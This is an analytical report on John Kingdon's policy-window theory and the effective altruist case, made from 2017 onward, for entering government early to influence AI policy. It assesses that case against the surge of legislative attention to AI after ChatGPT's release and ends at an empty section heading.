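# Entering government early to be ready for AI policy windows: the argument and how it fared after 2022

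## What a policy window is, and how AI reached the top of the agenda

A policy window is a short period in which an issue has official attention and a change of policy becomes possible. The term comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, and the idea underlies career advice that circulated from about 2017. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, expected that governments would one day have to deal with advanced AI. They advised people who worried about the technology to take jobs in and near government beforehand, so that they would have the seniority, contacts and trust to act when that happened. AI drew attention in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It is harder to judge whether the people who had prepared got what they hoped for, and doing so requires some knowledge of Kingdon's theory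 and of how much attention AI drew and when.

### Three streams and the people who join them

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon asked why officials take up some subjects and leave others alone. The book drew on interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mainly on transport and health, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Kingdon described a messier process than one in which officials notice a problem, experts lay out the options, and somebody picks the best one. He borrowed the picture from Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 had compared universities and other large organisations to garbage cans into which people had thrown problems and solutions separately.

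The multiple streams framework, Kingdon's version of the idea, assumes that officials have far too little time and face ambiguity. In *Travelling Far and Wide?*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. One can see COVID-19 as a matter of public health, civil rights, economic policy or globalisation, and more data will not settle which it is. Officials facing such ambiguity seldom start with firm preferences, so whoever frames the issue for them has some power over what they end up wanting.

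Three streams of activity then run side by side, each largely at its own pace:

- In the problem stream, a condition that people have lived with becomes a problem that government ought to solve. A statistic worsens, reports come back that an existing programme is failing, or there is a focusing event, a sudden event that draws public and official attention.
- In the policy stream, specialists float proposals, criticise them and recombine them. Kingdon called this "softening up", and it can take years or decades. The proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible and affordable, to fit the specialists' values, and to stand some chance of a majority.
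- The political stream consists of elections, the balance of parties, the pressure of interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

Policy changes when somebody joins the three streams, which Kingdon called coupling, and coupling is most likely while a window is open. Herweg and colleagues add that a window can open in the problem stream or the political stream but never in the policy stream, so even an excellent proposal cannot open one by itself. The proposal must already exist when the window opens, because attention moves on faster than anyone can write and test a new one. Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as Kingdon put it in a passage quoted in Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018).

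These advocates are policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and try to join it to a problem when a window opens. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues write in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that they may be elected or unelected officials, members of interest groups or engaged citizens. According to Cairney, successful entrepreneurs tell a persuasive story about the problem, keep a workable solution ready, and spend years earning trust and learning the language used where decisions are made. They are not necessarily wise, and Herweg and colleagues point out that an entrepreneur may have stumbled on a pet proposal and may push it for career reasons.

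How much a policy entrepreneur can do depends on the size of the arena. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in federal politics to surfers waiting for a big wave, implying that conditions outside their control explain most of what happens. Unlike in Washington, a single person has influenced all three streams in some smaller places. The cases Cairney collects include a Canadian municipal emergency plan with $100,000 of funding.

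An issue that reaches the agenda must also get through a second stage before it becomes policy. Later scholars called this stage the decision window, in which a politician with real authority has to assemble a majority through concessions and package deals. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a recent refinement in which the first stage produces commitments to act but no finished proposal. Cairney gives the British example of "prevention", the idea of helping people before their problems became expensive, which ministers embraced enthusiastically with very little idea of what anyone would do to carry it out.

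### Which windows people can foresee, and why they close

Some policy windows open on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, a budget falls due or an election is held. Others follow an air crash or an unexpected election result. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, derived four types from Kingdon's book: routine political windows, which fixed procedures open; discretionary political windows, which individual politicians choose to open; spillover windows, which open for one issue because a related issue already has one; and random windows, which crises open.

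Howlett then tested how random the process is, using mentions of six issues in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992. He used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of counts into regular waves and would show no strong rhythm if attention came and went by chance. All six issues showed a strong rhythm. Mentions of acid rain followed yearly and half-yearly cycles, constitutional questions a half-yearly cycle, and capital punishment a thirty-month cycle. Cairney concludes from this work that elections are the most frequent source of windows, and that planning for one may be more sensible than waiting for an accident. That is fair, but a rhythm in how often legislators return to a familiar subject is weak evidence about when a new one will arrive. In 2017, AI had no expiring statute and no established place in the calendar.

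Windows can close because participants feel that a new law has dealt with the problem, because they fail to act, or because the event that opened the window has passed. The Indonesian lecture notes *Agenda Kebijakan* list these three reasons from Kingdon. In the United States, for example, support for stricter gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Few bills move that fast. The timing of openings in the political stream also depends on changes of majority and administration, which come every two, four or eight years.

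The framework is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Mucciaroni complains that nothing could refute it as a whole. It defines the agenda as the conditions that officials regard as problems, so every item on the agenda is bound to be one that some official regarded as a problem. Mucciaroni also thinks the framework is better at explaining when agendas change than why they do, and that it neglects slow-moving factors such as institutions, ideology and the lasting effects of earlier policy. Petridou and colleagues concede that nobody can know in advance whether a given event will turn out to be a focusing event. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that focusing events do not open windows automatically, and that much depends on whether organised groups are already in place to use them.

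Researchers have often used Kingdon's theory loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on the theory, but only 334 said in their abstracts that they applied it. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, judged that most empirical applications engage only superficially with wider policy theory. Defenders have since written testable hypotheses and proposed indicators for each stream, such as sudden changes in social statistics, acceptable cost and the strength of organised opposition. These may improve guesses about whether an issue is ripe, but they don't predict when a window will open.

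Kingdon's framework gives qualified support to planning a career around a policy window. It implies that people must prepare before the window opens, and that attention tends to be wasted when no proposal is ready. It does not imply that they must work in government, since Kingdon's entrepreneurs work both inside and outside it. Nor does it measure counterfactual influence, which is the difference a person made compared with what would have happened if someone else had held the post.

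### Effective altruism and career capital

Effective altruism took shape from about 2009, first around Oxford and then also in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its adherents ask how a given amount of money or working time can help others most, and they compare whole causes as well as charities. Much of their early giving went to cheap health measures such as malaria nets. A growing part of the movement came to believe that it could do more good by preventing catastrophes that might kill a large share of humanity, because so much was at stake and few people worked on preventing them. AI was one of the risks that concerned them most. They feared that developers would build systems more capable than people without knowing how to make them pursue the intended aims, or that someone would use such systems to make weapons, including new pathogens. Many other people came to AI policy through concern about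 discrimination, privacy or military competition with China.

Career capital means the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials and reputation that a person can later use to have influence. The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, made the term common in the movement. An aide who has spent four years on the staff of a congressional committee knows how members amend a bill and which officials will return a call. Nobody can learn that in the two weeks after a chatbot makes the news. But career capital takes years to build, and some of it loses its value as contacts retire or lose elections, and expertise in one agency may be of little use in the next. In this report, "early positioning" means deciding to build career capital before AI became salient, in order to have influence when a policy window opened. "Early entrants" means everyone who worked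 in or near government on AI or related technology policy before November 2022, whatever their reason.

### AI policy before and after ChatGPT

Governments were already working on AI before then. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and in October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles without legal force. But the work was mostly strategy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied Kingdon's framework to 63 documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had gathered. They focused on research funding, access to data, skilled workers, economic growth and national security. The documents often mentioned ethics, but usually in broad statements with no specific policy attached, and they made little use of focusing events or indicators of social harm.

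Schiff called AI policy "nascent" and noted that relatively few countries had adopted formal regulation. The journal accepted the article on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT appeared, so it describes the field just before ChatGPT changed it. Citing work from as early as 2019, Schiff wrote that observers expected the 2020s to be a period of significant policymaking, and described a policy window that had "not yet closed". People had therefore foreseen some kind of opening within the decade, which partly answers the charge of hindsight, but Schiff's sources did not foresee that a consumer product would force it.

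Best, Robles and Mallinson (2024), in *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*, describe politicians and regulators confronting AI "seemingly overnight". They attribute this partly to ChatGPT requiring no programming, which meant that anyone, including legislators, could try it. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on advances in AI on 8 March 2023, where witnesses called for regulatory guardrails, according to Akin Gump's *House Oversight Committee Holds Hearing on AI* (2023). The Senate Judiciary Committee followed on 16 May with a hearing on rules for AI. By November, Britain had held the first international AI Safety Summit, and both the British and American governments had launched AI safety institutes.

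Whether ChatGPT's release counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. Under Birkland's, which Petridou and colleagues quote, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The release meets these criteria. But the definition also requires actual or potential harm that is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community, which fits the release poorly. The release hurt nobody in the way an oil spill does. It made a range of possible harms easier to imagine, and different people imagined different ones.

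Several counts show the surge in public and official attention to AI that began in late 2022. Most come from two editions of the yearly AI Index by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Measure | Before the surge | 2023 | Afterwards | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 75 countries | at most about 210 (2016) | 1,557 | 1,889 (2024) | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
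| AI-related laws passed by US states | 1 (2016) | 49 | 131 (2024) | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
| AI-related US federal regulations | – | 25 | 59 (2024) | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
| AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings | 5 (2017) | – | 102 (2025) | Stanford HAI, 2026 |

The figure of 210 follows from the report's statement that mentions grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024. These baselines are from five or six years before ChatGPT, so some of the growth must have come before its release, and the table cannot isolate its effect. The table does show that attention kept rising after 2023, contrary to the common impression that it peaked that year. State laws more than doubled in 2024, and state legislatures set another record in 2025.

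A later study by Schiff, which Signé summarises, found that social media discussion of AI drew legislators' attention to the subject only when it was about economics. Discussion of ethics had no such effect, even though legislators were themselves paying more attention to ethics.

After 2023, the direction of federal AI policy changed more than the amount of interest in it. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the 2023 debate as "far more fear-based" and finds that by 2025 the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress. R Street is a free-market think tank and was critical of the earlier mood. Congress also kept holding hearings. Freshfields' *AI on the Hill* (2025) counts six significant ones in April 2025 alone, even though Congress was off for two weeks that month. Industry supplied 37% of that year's AI witnesses, more than any other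 group.

An event closer to a textbook focusing event came in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented, on a mass scale. Authorities abroad opened investigations, and Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records renewed pressure on American lawmakers to act. By 3 August, the active bills in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) included a category of restrictions on companies that develop and deploy AI.

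## The case for entering government before AI became a political issue

A small group of writers connected with effective altruism concluded that 2017 was the right time for people worried about advanced AI to enter government, because political attention would come faster than anyone could build a career. They held this view even though few officials in Washington were asking about the technology, and the people who had thought longest about its dangers could not tell those officials what to do.

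### Getting into position before there was a policy to push

In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2017, Miles Brundage wrote that it was not yet clear which posts would be best for putting AI policy into practice over the long term. Brundage then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre that studied risks to humanity as a whole. The guide therefore advised readers to build career capital, aim gradually for more senior and relevant posts, and move if a change in the political climate favoured a different agency. Seniority would help wherever decisions were eventually made, and work on drones or driverless cars could serve as training. Brundage guessed that less than 10% of all AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later.

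Carrick Flynn worked at the same institute, recruiting its staff and managing its AI strategy programme. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) gave the fullest early statement of the argument. It began by complaining that the big research questions were too tangled for ordinary researchers to work on. These included whether one leading AI project would be safer than many, whether developers should publish their work, and how rival states could avoid an arms race. Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for turning such questions into ones that an economist or a lawyer could answer. According to the post, very few people could do this. Flynn had tried and failed, and knew no way to identify people with the talent except by whether they had already succeeded.

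Until somebody did that work, advocates had almost no policies to recommend. Nobody knew whether to ask for a national AI laboratory, strict liability for AI accidents, or tighter or looser intellectual property law. A wrong guess could do lasting harm, because it is hard to pass the opposite of a law one has just lobbied for, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Flynn thought only three recommendations were safe under most assumptions: governments should fund safety research, commit to a principle of common good, and avoid arms races. Flynn tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments in neutral countries. Brundage, who read a draft, doubted that any detailed proposal would hold up when people knew so little.

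This left many able people with nothing useful to do yet, and Flynn advised them to prepare. Depending on how long the research took and how fast AI developed, there might be only a "very narrow window of time" for a "massive, sophisticated mobilization of altruistic talent". Anyone who waited for the research before preparing might be too late. Flynn recommended that people go to graduate school, gather credentials and contacts, and seek positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, even where the odds of getting one were low. Flynn also listed party politics, lobbying, think tanks and policy jobs at technology companies, and wanted the people who took them to form a career network within the movement.

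Flynn's window would open when researchers knew what to recommend and close when advanced AI arrived, with public attention playing almost no part. Kingdon's window, by contrast, can open before specialists have finished their work. Flynn's plan works well if the research comes first, but if public attention comes first, it leaves well-placed people with only three, perhaps four, recommendations to give officials.

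Some of the best arguments for entering early came from readers who thought Flynn too patient. One, who claimed an inside view of the policy world, commented on Flynn's post that AI would "not remain neglected for long". Officials in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but they had noticed when Vladimir Putin spoke that month about AI's strategic importance. Other groups would soon bring their own proposals, most with less concern for rigour or human welfare, and would gain standing by being useful. Early influence tends to bring more later, so even people who were unsure what to recommend risked losing influence by keeping quiet. Early movers could also frame the subject. An official who first encountered AI as a safety problem might continue to see it that way, which was less likely for one who first encountered it as a contest for military advantage.

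Another reader compared AI policy with medicine, arguing that ten clever outsiders theorising about the medical establishment would come up with nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. If good AI strategy depends on how agencies and companies behave, then people who work inside them are already doing some of the research that Flynn wanted them to wait for. Their years before a policy window opens can therefore be useful even if they never reach a senior post.

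Flynn has marked the post "No longer endorsed" on the Effective Altruism Forum, without giving a date or reason. The LessWrong copy has no such label. In eight comments on the forum, Flynn neither explains the change nor replies to a reader who asked, three years later, whether the research had become any clearer. Flynn may have changed position on the advice to hold back from proposing policy, on the importance of a rare research talent, or on government careers themselves, so the label is not good evidence against early positioning in particular.

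### A crisis some decades away

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, added the political mechanism that Flynn had left out. In 2018 Ngo publicly debated the value of careers in AI policy with Ben Pace in Berkeley. Pace doubted that policy was a good place to look for large results. Ngo afterwards wrote up both positions.

Ngo expected that in a few decades AI systems would begin to disrupt politics and the economy while still less capable overall than people. They might put many people out of work, breach computer security on a large scale, help to design more destructive weapons, manipulate people psychologically, or do something nobody had predicted. Governments would then panic, and advisers on AI policy would have real influence, so it would matter a great deal who they were. Ngo hoped they would be competent people who shared the movement's concerns, were already the obvious choice for the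 posts, and had spent decades working out which measures would help. The idea drew partly on Milton Friedman's remarks on how crises bring about change.

The argument depends on AI developing slowly, an assumption Ngo stated. If systems went from harmless to overwhelming within a few months, governments would have no warning shocks to react to and no time to take advice.

Ngo argued that governments were worth trying to influence because of their size and their power to coerce, and credited them with driving the eradication of smallpox and the development of space technology and the internet. The movement was small, but it had unusual assets for this work: ties to leading universities and technology companies, enough money for extensive lobbying, and probably some members whose university friends would end up in high office. It lacked popular support, but Ngo did not think this was crucial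 for narrowly targeted measures. It also did not yet know what those measures should be, which Ngo thought made policy research even more valuable.

Ngo's version is much closer than Flynn's to Kingdon's theory. A shock opens the window in the problem stream, and advisers bring a proposal that specialists have worked on for years. It also depends less on predicting the future, since any of several shocks would send officials looking for advice. But it does depend on whom they ask, and a frightened minister could turn to company executives, generals or people who had recently been on television. Ngo's answer is that people have to become "the obvious choice" beforehand, which takes a career.

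### From argument to career advice

80,000 Hours gave the argument its most practical form in January 2019, when it published Niel Bowerman's *Working in US AI policy*. The charity hired Bowerman as its specialist on AI policy careers and offered help to US citizens who wanted one. The research included conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, outside advisers, and scientists at AI companies.

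The text now online is a revision, which 80,000 Hours' *Long-term AI policy* archive dates to July 2023, well after ChatGPT had drawn attention to the subject. A summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019 preserves some of the original wording. It said there was room for hundreds of people in roles that "may one day allow them to work on" the most relevant parts of AI policy. The revision drops "one day". It also changes "a chance" that someone on this path would have little social impact to "a significant chance". The original thus implied a longer wait and stated the risk of failure more mildly. The revision also suggests that, because AI now gets more attention, people may do better in jobs that involve AI or emerging technology directly, whereas a general government post had earlier seemed a good enough place to start.

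Much of the case concerns how much influence a single official can have. Elected politicians are generalists, so they rely on specialists inside government to shape their priorities as well as carry out their decisions. Most of the mid-level and senior employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could give an example of having had a large effect, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. The charity could not check these stories, and took them to show only that such officials feel influential. The interviewees also said they had more often done good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm. Such influence is easy to overlook, and it would be especially valuable when a frightened government was legislating in a hurry.

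80,000 Hours also estimated the money at stake by dividing the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels of government. The top layer of the civil service is the Senior Executive Service, with about 7,000 posts. Just above it are some 4,000 political appointees, chosen by the president or an agency head, who normally leave when the administration changes. The budget came to about $700,000 a year per federal employee, $142 million per person across the two senior groups, and $425 million per political appointee.

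These figures do not follow from the stated budget of $1.2 trillion, which would give $300 million per appointee, but they fit a budget of about $1.7 trillion. Probably somebody updated the table in 2023 and left an older total in the sentence above it, in which case the method predates the revision. The amounts are upper bounds on average, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, because the method counts the same dollar again at every level.

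80,000 Hours had three further reasons for optimism. It thought that fewer people competed for each unit of influence in government because the pay was lower than in industry. Government was also short of people who understood AI, and speakers had complained about this at every conference on national security and technology that 80,000 Hours had attended. Finally, someone who never got near AI policy could still work on pandemics or on preventing war between great powers, or leave with skills that other employers wanted, so a career spent waiting for a policy window that never opened would not be a total loss.

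One reason for entering government early does not depend on a policy window. 80,000 Hours suggested that the most valuable contribution might be to notice a policy trap, a choice that is hard to reverse later, before anyone else did. By the time everyone can see such a trap, it is often too late. An official in an obscure office might notice one even in a quiet year.

By 2021 the argument also had a funder. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the movement's work on AI, ran a Technology Policy Fellowship open to people who knew little about policymaking. Luke Muehlhauser led its grants on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and norms that steer how AI is developed and used. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, recommended building credibility "both deserved and perceived over many years of dedicated service" to prepare for "AI crunch time",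 the period in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. Muehlhauser thought that this period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. Many of the decisions would fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to technology companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps to a few semiconductor companies.

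Four years after Flynn's post, research had still not settled which goals to pursue. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster progress in AI would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. There might even have been less agreement than a few years before. Muehlhauser saw this as a reason for people to position themselves for later influence. People who do not yet know what they will want from government can still gain the standing to ask for it, and time spent in or near important jobs will teach them what people in those jobs can do.

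### Five premises

One can put the common argument of these writers into five premises:

1. A policy window for AI will open during the working lives of people who prepare now.
2. The window will be short compared with the time it takes to become influential.
3. Trust, seniority and contacts take years to build.
4. When the window opens, officials will turn to people they already know.
5. Few other people who understand advanced AI and worry about its worst risks will be ready.

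If all five premises are true, people who share the concern have good reason to enter government before the subject becomes popular. If premise 2 is false, they can wait to join until the window opens. If premise 4 is false, an outsider with a good memo will have as much influence as an old colleague. If premise 5, which concerns counterfactual influence, is false, the outcome will be just as good without the person who prepared.

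None of the authors states all five premises, and they had very different dates in mind. In the table, a dash means the premise plays little part in the author's argument.

| Author | 1. Window opens | 2. Short | 3. Trust takes years | 4. Officials ask people they know | 5. Few others ready | Time span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brundage, 2017 | assumed | – | yes | – | yes | no date, sudden advances possible |
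| Flynn, 2017 | yes, once research is clear | yes | yes | – | implied | no date |
| Ngo, 2018 | yes, after a shock | implied | implied | yes | implied | a few decades |
| 80,000 Hours, 2019 | yes, as "critical junctures" | – | yes | partly | yes | "one day" |
| Muehlhauser, 2021 | yes | doubtful | yes | implied | yes | starting 2025–2060 |

Premise 1 was the safest because it required only that governments take a serious interest in AI at some point in a forty-year career. By 2017, an ordinary reader could foresee that.

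Premise 2 is weaker than it looks because it depends on how long crunch time lasts, which Muehlhauser estimates at two to fifteen years. If it lasts two years, someone who starts at the beginning will still be learning the job when it ends. In fifteen years, the same person could take a degree, join an agency and gain some authority with years to spare. Kingdon's windows are much shorter than either, but one period of rising concern might contain several, so a person who missed the first could be ready for a later one.

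These texts assert more about premises 3 and 4 than they demonstrate, but other sources offer support. The successful policy entrepreneurs Cairney describes had spent years earning trust. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, the November 2025 successor to Bowerman's article, describes policy as "highly network-driven" and advises people to meet as many others as they can, since it is rarely obvious which relationships will matter. This is a stronger reason to be known to officials than to become one, because a think-tank researcher or a company lobbyist can be known to officials too.

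Premise 5 is in tension with premise 1, because the more obvious it is that a window will open, the more people will prepare for it, and companies with billions at stake can prepare on a larger scale than a charity's readers. Flynn's impatient commenter saw this in 2017 and expected the movement's influence to shrink as AI policy became more commonplace and more ideological. Successful recruitment would have a similar effect, since the two-hundredth person with the same concerns adds less than the twentieth. 80,000 Hours accepted that returns would diminish but thought this was a long way off. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world were mainly concerned with the long-term future, and that very few of them had the skills for AI governance.

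The argument's time spans matter as much as its premises. On Ngo's schedule, somebody who joined an agency in 2018 could expect to be senior before the shocks arrived, but ChatGPT came out in 2022, four years after that person joined. As late as November 2021, 80,000 Hours, in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, was still writing of what might happen "in the next few decades". It was referring to AI powerful enough to transform society, and a policy window can open long before such systems exist, but a reader planning a career would naturally have taken the phrase as a guide to how much time there was. A commenter on Flynn's post had warned in 2017 that there might be only one to five years to act in some areas of policy.

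The five premises also leave out the condition that the person in the right office must know what to do there. Flynn expected research to provide the answer, Ngo hoped for decades of research, and Muehlhauser reported that several years of trying had produced little. A trusted adviser with no settled view is poorly placed to propose good ideas but might still stop bad ones, which is how the officials interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought they had most often done good.

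### How many people would it take?

80,000 Hours turned the argument into a head count, which appears in the 2023 text but not in the 2019 summary. It expected that at least 20 senior offices would have a hand in policy on advanced AI, and wanted at least 20 senior people who understood the subject. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, the number of entrants needed is

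20 ÷ 0.10 = 200.

The charity separately estimated how likely promotion is, using what it called a very simplistic model in which only federal employees in Washington rise into the Senior Executive Service. It concluded that such an employee will spend an average of 6% of their career in the Service. The reasoning behind such a model is that, in a stable workforce, the average share of a career spent in top posts equals the number of top posts divided by the number of staff, so 6 top posts for every 100 staff would give an average of 6%.

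The article's own head counts, 7,000 posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington, give a lower average share of 1.9%. A share of 6% would require a workforce of about 117,000, so the estimate presumably uses a narrower count of staff.

Either way, the chance of ever reaching the Senior Executive Service is higher than the average share of a career spent in it, because nobody spends a whole career there. If those who get in stay for ten years of a forty-year career, an average share of 6% means that 24% of staff get in at some point, and an average share of 1.9% means that 7.6% do. The 10% in the head count falls between the two, so it is a reasonable guess for a typical employee over a full career. 80,000 Hours thought that graduates of the top law and policy schools had better odds, but it had collected no data on this.

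But a policy window opens at a particular time, and a person is less likely to hold a senior post at that time than to reach one at some point in a forty-year career. If 200 people enter, 20 of them eventually become senior, and each stays senior for a quarter of a career, then on average only five are in senior posts at once. Having 20 in senior posts at once would take about 800 entrants. These figures assume that the entrants are spread evenly across all ages. A group of graduates who all joined in 2018 would have almost nobody in senior posts in 2023 and many in 2045.

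### The bet as a product of probabilities

For one person, the bet pays off only if several things all happen. A window has to open, the person has to be senior at the time, the office has to be one that is handling the matter, and the person has to change the result. 80,000 Hours listed similar conditions in words and accepted that most people on this path would probably have little impact. As a formula, with each probability conditional on the ones before it:

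P(success) = P(window opens) × P(senior at the time) × P(right office) × P(changes the result)

In the following illustrative example, only the second number, 6%, has a source. It comes from 80,000 Hours and is the more generous of the two figures above.

| Step | Illustrative probability |
| --- | --- |
| A window opens during the person's career | 0.80 |
| The person is senior when it opens | 0.06 |
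| The person is in an office that handles the matter | 0.10 |
| The person changes the result | 0.20 |
| All four | 0.00096 |

The product is roughly 1 in 1,000. The last factor, 0.20, measures counterfactual influence. It means that four times out of five, the outcome would have been the same with someone else in the position.

On these numbers, about a thousand people would pursue careers in government for each decision the movement changed. That would be far too many if the decision only improved a paragraph in a reporting rule, but well worth it if the decision was an agreement that prevented a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours could therefore expect most people on the path to achieve little and still recommend it. The argument depends on how much good the best outcomes would do, which nobody can measure.

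The bet looks better for a group than for a person. Once a window has opened, each entrant in the example has a 0.0012 chance of changing the result (0.06 × 0.10 × 0.20). If 200 people enter and their careers are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

0.80 × (1 − 0.9988²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. Flynn and 80,000 Hours were both addressing a movement, and advice that is a long shot for each reader can be sensible for all of them together. Careers in government are not really independent, however. One election can remove a whole set of political appointees on the same day.

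The factors multiply, so tripling any one of them triples a person's chances, and the third seems the easiest to improve. 80,000 Hours advised people to become someone whose opinion others seek out, so that officials would consult them wherever in government the decision was made. Ngo's "obvious choice" is the same idea. If such a reputation raised the chance of being involved from 0.10 to 0.30, one person's odds would improve to about 1 in 350, and the odds for the group of 200 would rise to about 41%.

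The second factor depends most on timing. For someone only five years into a career, the chance of being senior might be nearer 1% than 6%, which cuts the product to about 1 in 6,000. The formula probably understates their influence, since it counts only senior officials. Congressional committee staff are often young and have considerable influence over legislation, and a junior aide may be the only person in the office who understands AI.

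## The case that government careers were too slow and too uncertain

Ben Pace, who debated Ngo in Berkeley in 2018, wanted people to take more long shots but thought government was a poor place to find any worth taking. The account of the debate comes from *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, where Ngo admits that it leans towards Ngo's own side. Pace edited the text a little and accepted its wording of the main disagreements as broadly accurate. Pace claimed no expertise, having spent no more than 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy as a career.

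### Pace's three claims and Ngo's replies

Pace's first claim was that a few extreme successes account for most of the good that small groups do. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. Wealth is an example, since the richest people have millions of times as much as someone near the middle. Pace thought the impact of small groups had become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution.

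Pace concluded from this, as a second claim, that people should put real effort into learning to use high-variance strategies, which usually achieve nothing and occasionally achieve a great deal. The third claim was that AI policy is a bad place both to win big and to learn this way of thinking. Pace believed that talented people could often find an opening and carry out a plan in other fields, but that this was much harder in policy. Pace's examples included politicians abandoning projects when the public loses interest.

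Ngo disagreed with all three claims to some degree. On the first, Ngo accepted that success had become more heavy-tailed but argued that success was different from impact. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, Ngo argued, MySpace would have, and the world would look much the same. Even executives at a company with billions of users have less freedom than they seem to, because they must keep users' trust and avoid antitrust cases. Ngo also claimed that information technology had done little for productivity, but withdrew this after a reader pointed to American productivity growth in the 1990s and early 2000s.

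The point about replacement also applies to Ngo's own advice. If MySpace would have replaced Facebook, another applicant would likewise have filled the government post. The advice therefore depends on concern about advanced AI being much rarer among officials than ambition is among entrepreneurs. That was plausible in 2018, but it is the same assumption as premise 5, which successful recruitment undermines.

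On the second claim, Ngo replied that entrepreneurs already have strong reasons to try risky ways of reaching millions of people, so they have probably tried most of them. Ngo saw a difficulty here, because a small group did seem to be having a large influence on risks to humanity's survival. Ngo tentatively answered with the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that several famous investors each made a fortune from one insight that suited its time. Likewise, Ngo thought, people who had been right about the importance of AI risk should not conclude that they were good at everything. They should pursue their unusual goal by ordinary means, just as the founder of a company with a strange product should still take the standard advice about raising money.

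One reader suggested that Pace and Ngo might disagree about how bad the situation was. A football team that is losing with five minutes left should take risks that a team in the lead should avoid. If Pace thought humanity was heading for disaster and Ngo did not, each had chosen a sensible strategy.

Against the third claim, Ngo cited the size and coercive power of governments. Ngo was not very worried that policy work would teach people the wrong habits, because like-minded people could do it together. The model was the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank that influenced Margaret Thatcher's policies. It had followed Milton Friedman's view that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The institute is a good example of preparing for a policy window, but its staff did so from outside government.

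### Where the disagreement came from

Much of the dispute was about which part of the problem was harder. Ngo thought that researchers would probably find a technical way to make advanced AI safe, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, which had perhaps an even chance of happening. Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but expected that people would probably implement it well if researchers found one.

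Let *s* be the chance that researchers find a solution and *i* the chance that people then implement it well. The chance of a good outcome is then *s* × *i*. Completely successful policy work would raise *i* to 1, adding *s*(1 − *i*) to that chance, while completely successful research would raise *s* to 1, adding (1 − *s*)*i*. In the table, only Ngo's 0.5 has a source. The other estimates are illustrative numbers that fit what each person believed.

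| | Solution found (*s*) | Implemented well (*i*) | Most that policy could add | Most that research could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ngo | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Pace | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

On these numbers, the two would recommend different careers even if they agreed on how much one official can do. But the formula leaves out the possibility that governments could slow development and give researchers more time. That would raise *s*, and someone with Pace's estimates ought to value it highly if it were possible.

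Ngo also gave more weight than Pace did to the possibility that advanced AI was far off and that progress would be gradual once it was close. If advanced AI came soon, a new official would have no time to be promoted, and if progress was sudden, Ngo's argument about a crisis would fail.

Finally, Ngo wanted a broad community, while Pace wanted a narrower, more committed one. Ngo argued that many able people do well inside an institution and badly on their own, and that they needed a default path. Both thought policy work was worth much more to someone who approached it strategically and looked for unusual openings.

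### What 80,000 Hours warned its own readers about

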